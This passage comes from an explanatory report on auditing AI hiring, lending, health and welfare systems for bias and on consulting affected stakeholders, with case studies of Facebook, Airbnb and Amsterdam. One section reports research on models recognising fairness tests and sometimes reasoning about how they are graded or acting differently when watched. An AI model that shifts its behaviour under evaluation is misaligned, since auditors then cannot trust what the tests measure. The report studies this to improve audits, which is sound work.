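Part of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 study found that software for matching résumés to jobs favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. Gao and colleagues think that developers' later training against discrimination first overcorrected, producing a preference for Black names, and then brought models closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this explanation: they favoured White names by 2.1 points in 2023, favoured Black names by 0.6 points in 2024, and showed no clear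 gap in 2026. But the panel contains only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence about that generation of models.

An audit's result also depends on what the model is asked to do. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study in which the same models favoured some groups when choosing whom to hire but penalised them when setting salaries. This may be because a salary estimate is partly a prediction of what people like the applicant earn, and men earn more on average. A yes-or-no hiring decision looks more like the textbook case of discrimination that developers train models to avoid.

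Studies also differ in how they signal group membership. In Keita and colleagues' main test, the male version of a résumé might say "technical lead" and the female version "people manager", so a recruiter could have had a reason to offer different pay. They reran 300 résumés, changing only the name, title and pronouns. The male version still received a higher pay estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap.

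In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four signals of a user's race: a first name, dialect, earlier conversations and a plain statement. Using 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice, they measured how each signal shifted the answers from those given to an unidentified user. The shifts for Black and White users were almost identical when the signal was the same, with a correlation of 0.98, but different signals for the same race produced shifts with a correlation of only 0.66. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others a bias against them. An auditor who uses only names therefore cannot assume that the results hold for other signals.

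The format of the test can also create differences. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked for a ranking of four candidates, being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of race they measured in rankings, although the data could not establish that the difference was real. Auditors and employers should both shuffle the order of candidates.

### Lending and health

Much larger gaps have appeared in lending. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 8,373 real US mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Each model received every application twice, once with the original neighbourhood's details and once with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with similar incomes. Three of the four models rejected the original version significantly more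 often. The worst case was Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one model rejected 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones.

The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, which a lender could leave out. The models had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. The gaps therefore show what such models can do with this information, but are weaker evidence of what lenders' systems do. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably narrow the gaps, and in some conditions widened them.

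Agarwal and colleagues also compared the reasons for rejection, which tell applicants what to fix before they reapply. When a model rejected both versions of an application, it usually listed more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood. This happened even with Mistral's model, whose rejection rates were nearly equal, so it would have passed an audit of decisions alone.

Young and Matthews looked for bias in pain treatment, where clinicians have often undertreated Black patients. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 cases, changing only the patient's race and sex. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and the models' pain ratings were equivalent across groups to within one point on a ten-point scale. The result for opioids is weaker, because the smaller study could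 not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. Responses varied far more between configurations than between patients of different race or sex within any one configuration. Depending on the configuration, the same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

Results from emergency care are less reassuring. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites an audit of 1.7 million outputs from nine models that found biases in all of them. Young and Matthews describe another study in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history led models to misjudge a patient's priority, while race, language and insurance did not. This suggests that auditors should vary patients' circumstances as well as their race and sex. They should also report the direction of each change, because the audit of children's triage found that a count of changed answers can hide whether a model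 underestimates or overestimates a group's urgency.

### Stereotypes, unequal help and political slant

Free text has no selection rate, so the auditor needs another way to measure differences. The simplest is to replace free text with multiple-choice questions. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), for instance, includes a stereotyped answer among the choices. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) objects that the results depend on arbitrary details, such as which of ten interchangeable formats the tester uses to display the choices.

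Counting words in the text a model writes is closer to real use. Keita and colleagues had models write short recommendations based on résumés, and found that those about women used more words for warmth and fewer for drive and competence. The difference shrank sharply once they excluded words that they had put in the résumés. An auditor has to make this check, or the test may only show that the model copies its input.

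Models can help some users less than others. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but refused almost none when users wrote in a dialect associated with Black Americans. Answers to the dialect prompts were also less filtered, so fewer refusals did not simply mean better service. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found a related pattern, with stronger stereotypes when the prompt named the user as a dialect speaker than when the user wrote in dialect. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) cites a housing audit in which GPT-4 recommended different areas to people of different races, and its default recommendations most resembled those for White people.

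Tests for political slant also use pairs, such as matching requests from opposing sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether a model gives both sides equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* describes OpenAI's own test, which checks for five faults, including dismissing users' views, amplifying them and volunteering political opinions.

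### What developers publish, and who does the grading

Developers now publish some bias results with their models. One of Anthropic's model reports covers political even-handedness, the BBQ bias benchmark and election integrity. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 includes a test in which a user gives a typically male or female name and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. An older model, GPT-4o, compares the answers and rates any harmful stereotypes. The test has more than 600 prompts, chosen because GPT-4o-mini often gave biased answers to them.

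OpenAI divides the result by ten before publishing it, because it considers the prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary use. The published figure is therefore an estimate of bias in ordinary conversations, and its accuracy depends on that factor. Prompts that exposed an old model's stereotypes may not expose a new model's. The test in the report covers only gender, although OpenAI's earlier study of ChatGPT also covered four racial and ethnic groups and 66 kinds of task. That study was mainly in English and relied on common US names.

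Using one model to grade another lets auditors compare thousands of answers, but the scores then depend partly on the grader's judgment. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade political answers, including its own, and had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts to check the scores. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but never did what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score may therefore partly reflect how strictly Claude graded such answers.

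OpenAI says that GPT-4o's ratings agreed with those of human raters. This is the right kind of check, but it has to cover each group separately, since a grader that agrees with people on average could still be harsher on answers to women. When outputs differ only in the user's name, the auditor can also remove the name before grading.

### Do the results predict what happens in use?

Names signal class as well as race. When Morla and colleagues asked a model what it inferred from their test names, its guesses about social class correlated with its guesses about race. Using several names per group helps rule out the quirks of any one name, but it doesn't separate race from class if all the names share the same associations. Other signals, such as membership of a professional society, have their own associations. This seriously complicates explaining why a model treats groups differently. It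 matters less for deciding whether to fix the difference, because an applicant whom the model rejects for a name that sounds poor and Black loses the interview whether race or class caused the rejection.

A bigger weakness is that the prompts are artificial. Karvonen and Marks showed that adding a few lines about the employer can produce an 11-point gap in a model that had seemed unbiased, and their own prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. The evidence on agents is even weaker. Morla and colleagues let models request more information before deciding, but no tool ran and the models received no reply. An auditor hired by the supermarket chain can avoid much of this problem by using the chain's actual prompt, advertisements and tools, and by swapping the names on real past applications. The result would apply to that setup until someone edited the prompt.

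Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and later asked them the purpose of the request. In 89% of cases, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias. They ranked all the candidates equal every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may just reflect the otherwise identical content. When the applications also varied in quality, models identified the request as a fairness test without being asked in only 2% of cases.

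A model that recognises a test doesn't always change its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models complied noticeably differently when they thought they were being observed, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as before. But *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that measured gender bias shifts when the prompt makes the test's purpose more obvious. It is also uncertain how often models recognise tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that a question that reveals recognition in one model can do no better than chance in another, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) warns against treating recognition as a single ability.

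In practice, auditors can make the test look like ordinary work. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, the model reasoned in some artificial tests about how it was being graded, but it very rarely did so in simulations of ordinary use. With the supermarket chain's agreement, an auditor could send the two applications in each pair on different days, mixed in with real ones. The auditor would need a way to stop managers from inviting applicants who don't exist, and could then compare the results with the model's logged decisions on real applicants.

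## Where does stakeholder consultation fit into an audit?

An auditor can test only for problems that somebody has thought of. In the supermarket audit, the auditor discovered that the tool filed bakery experience under "customer service" only by tracing applications through every stage. A few applicants who had run bakery counters could have pointed the auditor to the problem at the start by mentioning that they had supervised staff there. The Eticas Foundation, which works on community-led audits, says more generally that auditors' own hypotheses often limit what an audit covers.

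Stakeholder consultation means asking people whom a system affects, people who use it and people with expert knowledge of it to shape or judge its audit. They know different things:

| Stakeholders | In the supermarket audit | What they may know |
|---|---|---|
| People the system judges | Applicants, both successful and rejected | Which questions confused them and what experience the tool overlooked |
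| Users | Store managers who act on the recommendations | When they override the tool, and why |
| Workers | Shop staff, and recruiters whose work the tool changes | What the job requires in practice |
| Advocacy groups | A disability charity | Patterns across many people's complaints |
| Domain experts | Occupational psychologists | Whether a test measures the ability to do the job |
| People affected without using the system | Jobseekers whom the online form put off | Why they are missing from the data |

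### How auditors find, pay and protect participants

People who build or assess AI systems tend to consult whoever is easiest to reach. In a survey for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32% of practitioners said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved any of them. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of how AI projects recruit participants, lists 24 papers that involved people who use a system's decisions and 14 that involved people the decisions are about. Kim and colleagues designed their assessment to include affected communities, but interviewed nobody from those communities in their two trials. For the housing tool, they interviewed three of its users and none of the people it assesses.

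Where an auditor recruits also influences who takes part. For *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues wanted ordinary people to audit a search engine, but they advertised on a university campus, and their 21 participants were largely students and university staff. For *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people want to know about automated decisions, researchers approached people in person at an apartment complex known to be popular with retirees. Recruiting is easier for an auditor of a hiring tool, because the employer already has the applicants' addresses. The supermarket chain could email a random sample of past applicants, including those who were rejected or gave up halfway, and ask them to reply directly to the auditor.

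When affected people are hard to find, auditors can consult advocacy groups instead. When the audit firm O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) examined HireVue's recruitment software, it interviewed organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, according to the firm's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020). Such groups hear about many cases and can speak more freely than an applicant who still wants the job. But they mostly hear from people who complain, so an auditor should also talk to some applicants.

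Rezk and colleagues paid each participant £40 in cash for a two-and-a-half-hour workshop. Auditors who don't pay participants will hear mainly from people who can afford an unpaid afternoon. The fee should be the same whatever participants say, and it should come through the auditor so that nobody feels they are working for the company.

Participants also need protection. A rejected applicant may want to apply again, and a shop assistant may fear a manager's reaction, so the auditor should withhold names from the company and remove identifying details. Communities can lose control of what they contribute. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies may use Indigenous cultural material to train AI and return nothing to the people it came from. It is safest to agree in writing, before the first meeting, on who may use participants' contributions and for what.

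### What consultation can decide at each step

Consultation at the start of an audit adds to the list of harms. In a note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, ORCAA suggests writing each harm in the form "It would be a problem if", followed by a particular stakeholder and what might happen to them. This helps because an auditor can't measure a complaint as general as "the tool is unfair to parents". If the concern is instead written as "it would be a problem if parents who took two years off scored lower than equally experienced applicants", the auditor can largely work out which scores to compare.

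Participants can then help choose the groups to compare, often by showing that a category is too broad. For example, an online form may stop blind applicants but not applicants with limited hand movement, and an average for all disabled applicants could hide that difference. However, the smaller groups may have too few people to compare.

The next decision is which error is worse. Among the 500 applicants in group Y, switching from the calibrated hiring tool discussed earlier to the one with equal error rates would save 48 capable people from rejection and send 48 more unsuitable people to interview. Statistics can show that the exchange is one for one, but not whether it is worthwhile. Applicants will probably think it is, but the managers who conduct the extra interviews may disagree, and the auditor should record both views.

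Consultation can also help settle which explanations for a gap in outcomes between groups are acceptable. ORCAA's slides for the California State Assembly, *Algorithm Audits* (2025), describe this as a loop. The auditor compares the groups' outcomes and, if the gap is big, asks the parties to negotiate whether some valid factor explains it. If they accept one, the auditor adjusts for it and compares again. The loop ends when the remaining gap is small or nobody can offer another valid explanation.

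The negotiation can be hard. US mortgage lenders would defend credit scores as a measure of whether people repay. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, an article on ORCAA's methods, points out that these scores have long counted mortgage payments but began to count rent only in 2014, and only in some versions. A tenant who always paid on time could therefore look less reliable than a homeowner who did the same. A data scientist can calculate the racial gap with or without adjusting for credit scores, but has no special authority to decide which figure is fair.

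Someone must also decide how large a gap between groups is big enough to matter. When Colorado drafted rules on discrimination in life insurance, with ORCAA's help, officials discussed with stakeholders what makes two applicants similar. The draft let insurers adjust for the type and size of the policy and the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use. An insurer would have to investigate further if a racial difference in approvals was statistically significant and exceeded 5 percentage points. Unlike statistical significance, which can be calculated, the 5-point threshold is a judgment about how much inequality people should tolerate.

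Once the auditor has found a problem, the people affected can judge whether a proposed remedy would help them. Rezk and colleagues gave participants filters for the search results and a button that evened out the representation of different countries and languages. One participant compared filtering to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". The criticism was apt, because the better of the system's two ranking programs only re-sorted 100 pages that the cruder one had picked.

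Finally, consultation can show whether people understand the report. *Information That Matters* recruited jobseekers and retirees with little or no experience of AI, and an auditor should try out a draft on similar readers. The auditor can give a rejected applicant the report and their own rejection letter, then ask whether the audit covered the software used to reject them. This is a better test than asking whether the report seems clear, since people may be too polite to say no.

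### What consultation cannot do

Auditors can't estimate a selection rate from consultation. Suppose 20 former applicants volunteer for a panel and 15 of them were rejected. This doesn't mean that the tool rejects 75% of applicants, because people with a grievance are more likely to volunteer. An individual applicant usually can't detect discrimination either, because she knows her own result but not that of an equally qualified man. A complaint is a reason to test the tool for discrimination, but the auditor shouldn't skip the test just because nobody complained.

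A panel also can't waive other people's rights or authorise a company to break the law. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 members of the public about AI in government, and 79% agreed that systems should take people's backgrounds into account to address past inequalities. An employer who did this by giving applicants extra points for their race could be committing disparate treatment, even if the policy were popular.

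### Interviews and panels

Interviews are best for finding harms, because people can describe experiences they would not share in a group. ORCAA's interviewers describe the system in plain language and ask, "How could this system fail for you?" They then ask what harm that failure would do, and how the system could succeed. The last question matters because an auditor who asks only about failures may recommend removing something that participants value. Kim and colleagues' interviews lasted one to two hours and covered each stage of a system's life, from the decision to build it to monitoring it in use.

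Panels are better for weighing one harm against another, because members hear from people with different interests. But a panel's answers depend on who its members are. Jackson and colleagues' participants each rated how risky a mistake would be in up to three of 13 government systems. The ratings followed the stakes to some extent, averaging 4.33 out of 5 for detecting immigration fraud and 3.29 for monitoring students' performance. But about 37% of the variation came from stable differences between participants, some of whom saw more risk across systems. Replacing two or three members of an eight-person panel could change its conclusion. An auditor can check for this by putting the same question to two panels separately.

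The wording of the question matters too. In the same study, 90% agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, while almost half agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider people's needs and well-being. About four in ten must have agreed with both. People may endorse almost any reasonable-sounding principle, so auditors should ask about concrete choices, such as the 48 capable applicants and 48 wasted interviews. They should also ask separately which groups are at risk and which to protect first, because Jackson and colleagues found that participants who noticed a bias did not necessarily make it a priority.

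### The ethical matrix

Interviews can produce dozens of concerns, which ORCAA organises in an ethical matrix, a table adapted from the work of the bioethicist Ben Mepham. Each row is a stakeholder group and each column is a concern. The auditor colours each cell based on how likely the problem is, how many people it would hurt and how badly, and whether it would break a law. Red marks a grave harm or a breach of a fixed rule, yellow marks a lesser worry, and green means that the stakeholder's wishes are met.

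Suppose the supermarket chain plans to add a timed game in which applicants sort groceries on a touchscreen. A small matrix might look like this:

| | A capable applicant fails | An unsuitable applicant passes | Someone can't finish the game | Screening is faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicants with limited hand movement** | Red: lose a job they could do | Yellow: may struggle in the job | Red: get no usable score | Green: hear back sooner |
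| **Other applicants** | Red: lose a job they could do | Yellow: may struggle in the job | Yellow: a lost connection could end the attempt | Green: hear back sooner |
| **Store managers** | Yellow: shifts stay unfilled | Yellow: more training and supervision | Yellow: complaints to handle | Green: fewer interviews |
| **The chain** | Yellow: fewer good staff | Yellow: more staff leave | Red: possible disability discrimination | Green: lower costs |

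The first two columns show that applicants bear the worst consequences of wrongful rejection, while both errors are only a moderate worry for the chain. If the chain alone set the cut-off, it would have little reason to treat wrongful rejection as the more serious error. The third column shows why applicants with limited hand movement need their own row. A single row for all applicants would probably be yellow, because most people can finish the game.

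In ORCAA's procedure, the auditor then turns the red cells into statistical tests and a list of repairs. The matrix should change over time as new groups and concerns emerge.

The colours are the weak point, because someone has to assign them. In the HireVue audit, stakeholders supplied the concerns, but ORCAA and HireVue discussed between themselves which were most pressing. An auditor could instead show the coloured table to the people interviewed and publish any disagreement. An auditor can also easily fill in a matrix without consulting anyone, as in the example above. MIT Sloan Management Review's article fills one in this way for a chatbot that gave harmful diet advice to people with eating disorders, and acknowledges that a real matrix would require interviews.

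### Audits by users and communities

Some researchers go further and let users or communities do part of the audit. IndieLabel, a 2022 tool, lets people look for bias in software that labels online comments as toxic, and then write a report for whoever is in charge of the software. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a similar tool for image generators. To design it, the researchers watched 11 users try to audit an image generator and interviewed seven developers, all of whom already used crowdsourcing platforms to find outside testers.

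Inside companies, audits that involve users sometimes depend on the initiative of individual employees. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) draws on interviews with 12 practitioners who had tried to involve users. Three had done so unprompted, hoping it would help them persuade colleagues to address fairness problems.

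The Eticas Foundation objects that these methods shift the work of auditing onto individual users, who may not know how to investigate a suspicion or build a case. The methods also exclude people with poor access to technology, even though automated decisions may affect them as much as anyone else.

The PHAWM project (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies), led by the University of Glasgow, tries to provide the missing support. *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing* (O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson, 2025) describes its method, which is a clickable diagram. Auditors first select whether the system predicts something or generates content, then how much of its workings they can see, and the diagram lists the steps that suit their answers. Participants record "events", a word chosen because "harm" is subjective, and rate each one for likelihood,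 size and whether it is good or bad.

In an early study, 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents considered how to audit two AI systems. One predicts which patients in Scotland will need hospital treatment within a year. The other, a prototype, analyses young children's speech to assess their bond with their caregivers. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants named effects missing from existing lists of AI harms. According to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), participants also wanted to record benefits and found a choice between pass and fail too restrictive. But they struggled to say how to measure the effects they had named. Step-by-step prompts and examples of past measurements helped, which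 suggests that participants and statisticians should work out the measurements together.

Zhao and colleagues doubt that one general tool can suit every community. They ran four workshops with 22 public school teachers in Hawaii, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. One ChatGPT answer about Captain James Cook mentioned that islanders welcomed him, tensions grew and he died there. It left out his attempt to kidnap the ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. A test for stereotypes or insults would probably not catch these omissions.

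The teachers proposed tools to identify an answer's sources, show whether it reflects a Western or a Native Hawaiian account, and flag problems. They wanted to trace a source's genealogy, meaning where its knowledge came from, because lineage is central to Hawaiian culture. This goes beyond the links that ordinary software can already attach to claims. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a community should audit such systems together and have a say in who the auditors are and what the audit is for. They expect the broader lesson to apply elsewhere, but not necessarily the specific designs, which came from a small group of teachers on one island.

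### What users noticed in search results, and what they missed

Rezk and colleagues' workshops allow a direct comparison between users' judgments and standard measurements. Participants searched a copy of Wikipedia with two ranking programs, one that matched keywords and one that used a neural network to rank pages by meaning. The researchers scored both on a common measure of whether relevant pages appear near the top, with 1 as a perfect score. For the query "famous doctor", the keyword program scored 0.09 and the neural one scored 1.

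By that measure, the neural program had nothing left to improve. But participants saw that the doctors it listed were mostly men and mostly European, and that Western sources kept appearing across searches. A score for a single query cannot measure this repetition, although the effect on what people learn may build up over years of searching.

The relevance measure could not have detected a skew towards men, but the researchers could have found one by counting. The users contributed by identifying what was worth counting. However, before the task the facilitators had shown them a search for "chemist" and encouraged them to think about the lack of women and ethnic minorities in the results. The study is therefore weak evidence that users would spot such a pattern unprompted.

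For the last task, the researchers added a few words to the entry for a woman called Helen Keaney, which lifted her biography from 17th place into the top five results for "Tylenol", a painkiller. Participants accepted the list as genuine until facilitators had prompted them several times to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues think participants trusted the neural program because it had done well in earlier tasks. This is plausible, but every workshop did the tasks in the same order, so there was no comparison group without that experience. Auditors can also plant a known fault to see how much a panel would overlook, just as they can add a disparity of known size to check a statistical test.

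### From a complaint to a test

Suppose a disability charity tells the supermarket's auditor that the grocery-sorting game excludes people with limited hand movement, because some run out of time and others close the page when they see the clock. The auditor records this as "It would be a problem if applicants who could do the job failed because of the time limit." That sentence raises three questions: whether these applicants fail more often, whether the time limit is the reason, and whether the job requires such speed.

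The first question needs data on disability, which employers often don't collect. The auditor therefore sends a voluntary question with each invitation to play, and keeps the answers away from the chain. The auditor also needs the list of invitations, because a log of games would omit anyone who never started. HireVue had this difficulty when it looked into candidates who dropped out: its data covered people who abandoned an assessment but not those who left before it began. The supermarket's results, which are invented, look like this:

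| | Limited hand movement | Other applicants | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 60 | 600 | |
| Started | 48 | 570 | |
| Finished | 30 | 540 | |
| Passed | 18 | 324 | |
| Pass rate among those who finished | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Pass rate among those invited | 30% | 54% | 0.56 |

An auditor who analysed only finished games would report perfect equality. Counting everyone invited gives a ratio of 0.56, with a *z* of about 3.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The auditor learned whom to count from the charity's complaint, although the complaint contained neither number.

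The second question calls for an experiment, because the obstacle could be the touchscreen rather than the clock. The auditor pays 40 volunteers with limited hand movement to play two equally hard versions, one timed and one untimed, with half starting on each. Suppose 14 pass the timed version and 27 pass the untimed one. Of the 17 people whose result changed, 15 did better without the clock, a statistically significant difference (McNemar's test statistic = 8.5). More time might help everyone, so the auditor repeats the experiment with 40 volunteers who don't have limited hand movement. If their passes rise only from 24 to 26, the time limit is a particular barrier for the first group. It may not be the only one, since 13 people in that group failed even the untimed version.

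To answer the third question, the auditor asks current shop staff to play both versions of the game and compares their scores with how accurately they stack shelves in a supervised trial. If the untimed score predicts their work about as well as the timed one, the untimed game is a less discriminatory alternative. If speed matters in the job, the chain will need a fairer way to measure it, such as a trial with the equipment an employee could use at work.

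The auditor then takes the possible remedies back to the charity and the volunteers. The vendor may prefer to offer extra time on request, which would leave the game unchanged for everyone else. Applicants may object that this would require them to reveal a disability to an employer before getting an interview. Removing the clock for everyone avoids this. There are only about 60 such applicants every six months, so new records alone may not be enough to show whether the change worked. The auditor should also invite the volunteers back to try the new version.

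## Does consultation change what companies do?

Consultation can find a problem without changing any decision. In the invented example, the supermarket chain acted on the disability charity's complaint, but a real company could thank the charity, mention the complaint in a report and keep the timer. Evidence that consultation finds problems therefore has to be judged separately from evidence that it changes decisions.

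The evidence that consultation finds problems is fairly encouraging. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies in fields such as logistics, agriculture and clinical care which suggest that frontline users notice risks that developers miss. The PHAWM study suggests the same. It is less clear how many of these problems a competent auditor would have found without consultation. To find out, researchers could give the same system to two audit teams, let only one consult the people affected, and compare which faults each team finds and which the company then repairs.

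Whether consultation changes decisions is harder to establish. The best evidence comes from a survey of practitioners and a few well-documented cases.

### Whom developers consult

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* compares 56 guidance documents from 29 public, international and civil society organisations with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations recommend involving stakeholders as a way to shift decision-making power. Only 11% of the practitioners gave a similar reason for consulting stakeholders, while 58% said they wanted to understand stakeholders' needs.

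They mostly consulted people who matter to sales. Among practitioners, 58% had involved typical end-users and 23% had involved domain experts. While 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public, a wider gap than the one already mentioned for affected non-users (32% against 11%). The researchers found no sign that practitioners were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. But only about five respondents had involved the public, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference for that group.

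Consultation also tended to come late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which usually happen after the developer has decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objective together with its users or the people it affects. One described pressure from management to "try and get the answers that we want".

These percentages are rough. Prolific, a website that pays research participants, supplied 99 of the 130 respondents and had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on screening questions. The sample was mostly male and based in the UK. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who favour it, so the industry may consult even less. The survey also asked about building systems rather than auditing them.

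Audits with public involvement seem to be rare, even among participatory projects. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 such projects and classed only six as participatory audits, six as public consultations and three as shared governance. These counts don't measure how common each type is, because they depend on what organisations publish and on searches mainly in English and German.

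### The civil rights audit of Facebook

In May 2018, Facebook began a two-year audit of its effects on civil rights at the urging of civil rights groups and some members of Congress. Laura Murphy, a civil rights expert, led it with Megan Cacace of Relman Colfax, the law firm that later monitored Upstart. Murphy and Cacace (2020) report in *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* that they consulted more than 100 organisations, which chose most of the topics, including discriminatory advertising and the fairness of algorithms. Facebook had not at first promised to publish anything, and Murphy credits pressure from advocates for changing that.

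The clearest change was in advertising. Facebook stopped US advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from choosing their audience by age, gender or ZIP code. However, it agreed to this in March 2019 to settle discrimination lawsuits, so the change can't be attributed to the audit alone. The audit's influence is easier to see in what Facebook promised beyond the settlement. The settlement required a public library of housing advertisements, where anyone can look up offers that Facebook never showed them. During the audit, Facebook agreed to add job and credit advertisements, though it was still building those sections when the audit ended.

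The civil rights groups secured much less change in how Facebook delivers advertisements. Even if an employer targets everyone, Facebook's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The federal housing department charged in March 2019 that this process discriminated too. In December 2019, researchers at Northeastern University and the non-profit Upturn published evidence that one of Facebook's restricted targeting tools could still produce biased audiences, even though it no longer used protected characteristics. Facebook responded with workshops, roundtables and expert meetings. Murphy and Cacace considered such meetings generally positive but too slow, because people were being harmed in the meantime.

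Facebook was also piloting a tool to check whether its models were equally accurate for different groups. Murphy and Cacace wanted such checks to be compulsory for every team, but the tool was voluntary and not all teams could use it. Murphy and Cacace could not judge how well the pilots worked, partly because Facebook had not given them full details.

Voting was the groups' most urgent concern from mid-2019. Facebook expanded its policy against voter suppression, but then exempted politicians from fact-checking and left up posts by President Trump that the auditors believed broke the policy. Some groups organised an advertising boycott. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, wrote in *Making Progress on Civil Rights* (2020) that the audit had had "a profound effect" on the company's thinking. Murphy and Cacace called Facebook's approach to civil rights "too reactive and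 piecemeal". Both could be right if the audit changed the company's thinking more than its decisions.

### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

At Airbnb, consultation led to continuing measurement of racial discrimination. Hosts can turn down many booking requests, and guests had long complained that some did so because of race. After a civil rights audit in 2016, Airbnb worked with civil rights and privacy organisations to develop Project Lighthouse, which it launched in 2020 to measure such discrimination in the United States. Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022) reports that, for the first results, Airbnb took a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021 and judged each guest's race from their first name and profile photo. Perceived race is a sensible measure because a host who discriminates also has to guess the guest's race.

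Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) compares the results for 2021 and 2023. The failure rates below follow from its figures:

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful bookings, guests perceived to be Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Successful bookings, guests perceived to be White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Failed bookings, guests perceived to be Black | 8.6% | 5.2% |
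| Failed bookings, guests perceived to be White | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Black failure rate ÷ White failure rate | 1.46 | 1.37 |

The gap in success rates nearly halved, but the relative difference in failure rates shrank much less. If failure rates had fallen by the same proportion for both groups, the gap would still have narrowed to about 1.7 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from making booking easier for everyone.

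Airbnb's account of its changes fits this reading. The company let more guests use Instant Book, which confirms a stay without the host's approval, and made pending requests more prominent so that fewer went unanswered. Another change more directly addressed a disparity shown by Project Lighthouse, which was that guests perceived to be Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews, which help guests get accepted. Airbnb made it easier for the booking guest's companions to receive their own reviews.

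Airbnb thanks groups including the NAACP for their guidance but doesn't say which change came from which suggestion. It also had no comparison group to show what would have happened without the changes. The update opens with praise from Murphy, who had worked with Airbnb since 2016 and so was not a detached observer. Still, the groups helped create a measure that Airbnb has published twice, so outsiders can check whether the gap is closing.

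### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

The fullest record comes from a city government, Amsterdam, which began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home, and more than half of investigations into new applications found no wrongdoing. The city trained a model on about 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, but not their gender, nationality or age.

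The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others. City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 and met the council twice more. In response to its comments, they cut the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, including age. The city continued with the project even though the council asked it in March 2022 to abandon it. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was disproportionate and affected citizens' fundamental rights.

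The bias tests came next. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by a newsroom unconnected with Airbnb's project, gives the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch citizens:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
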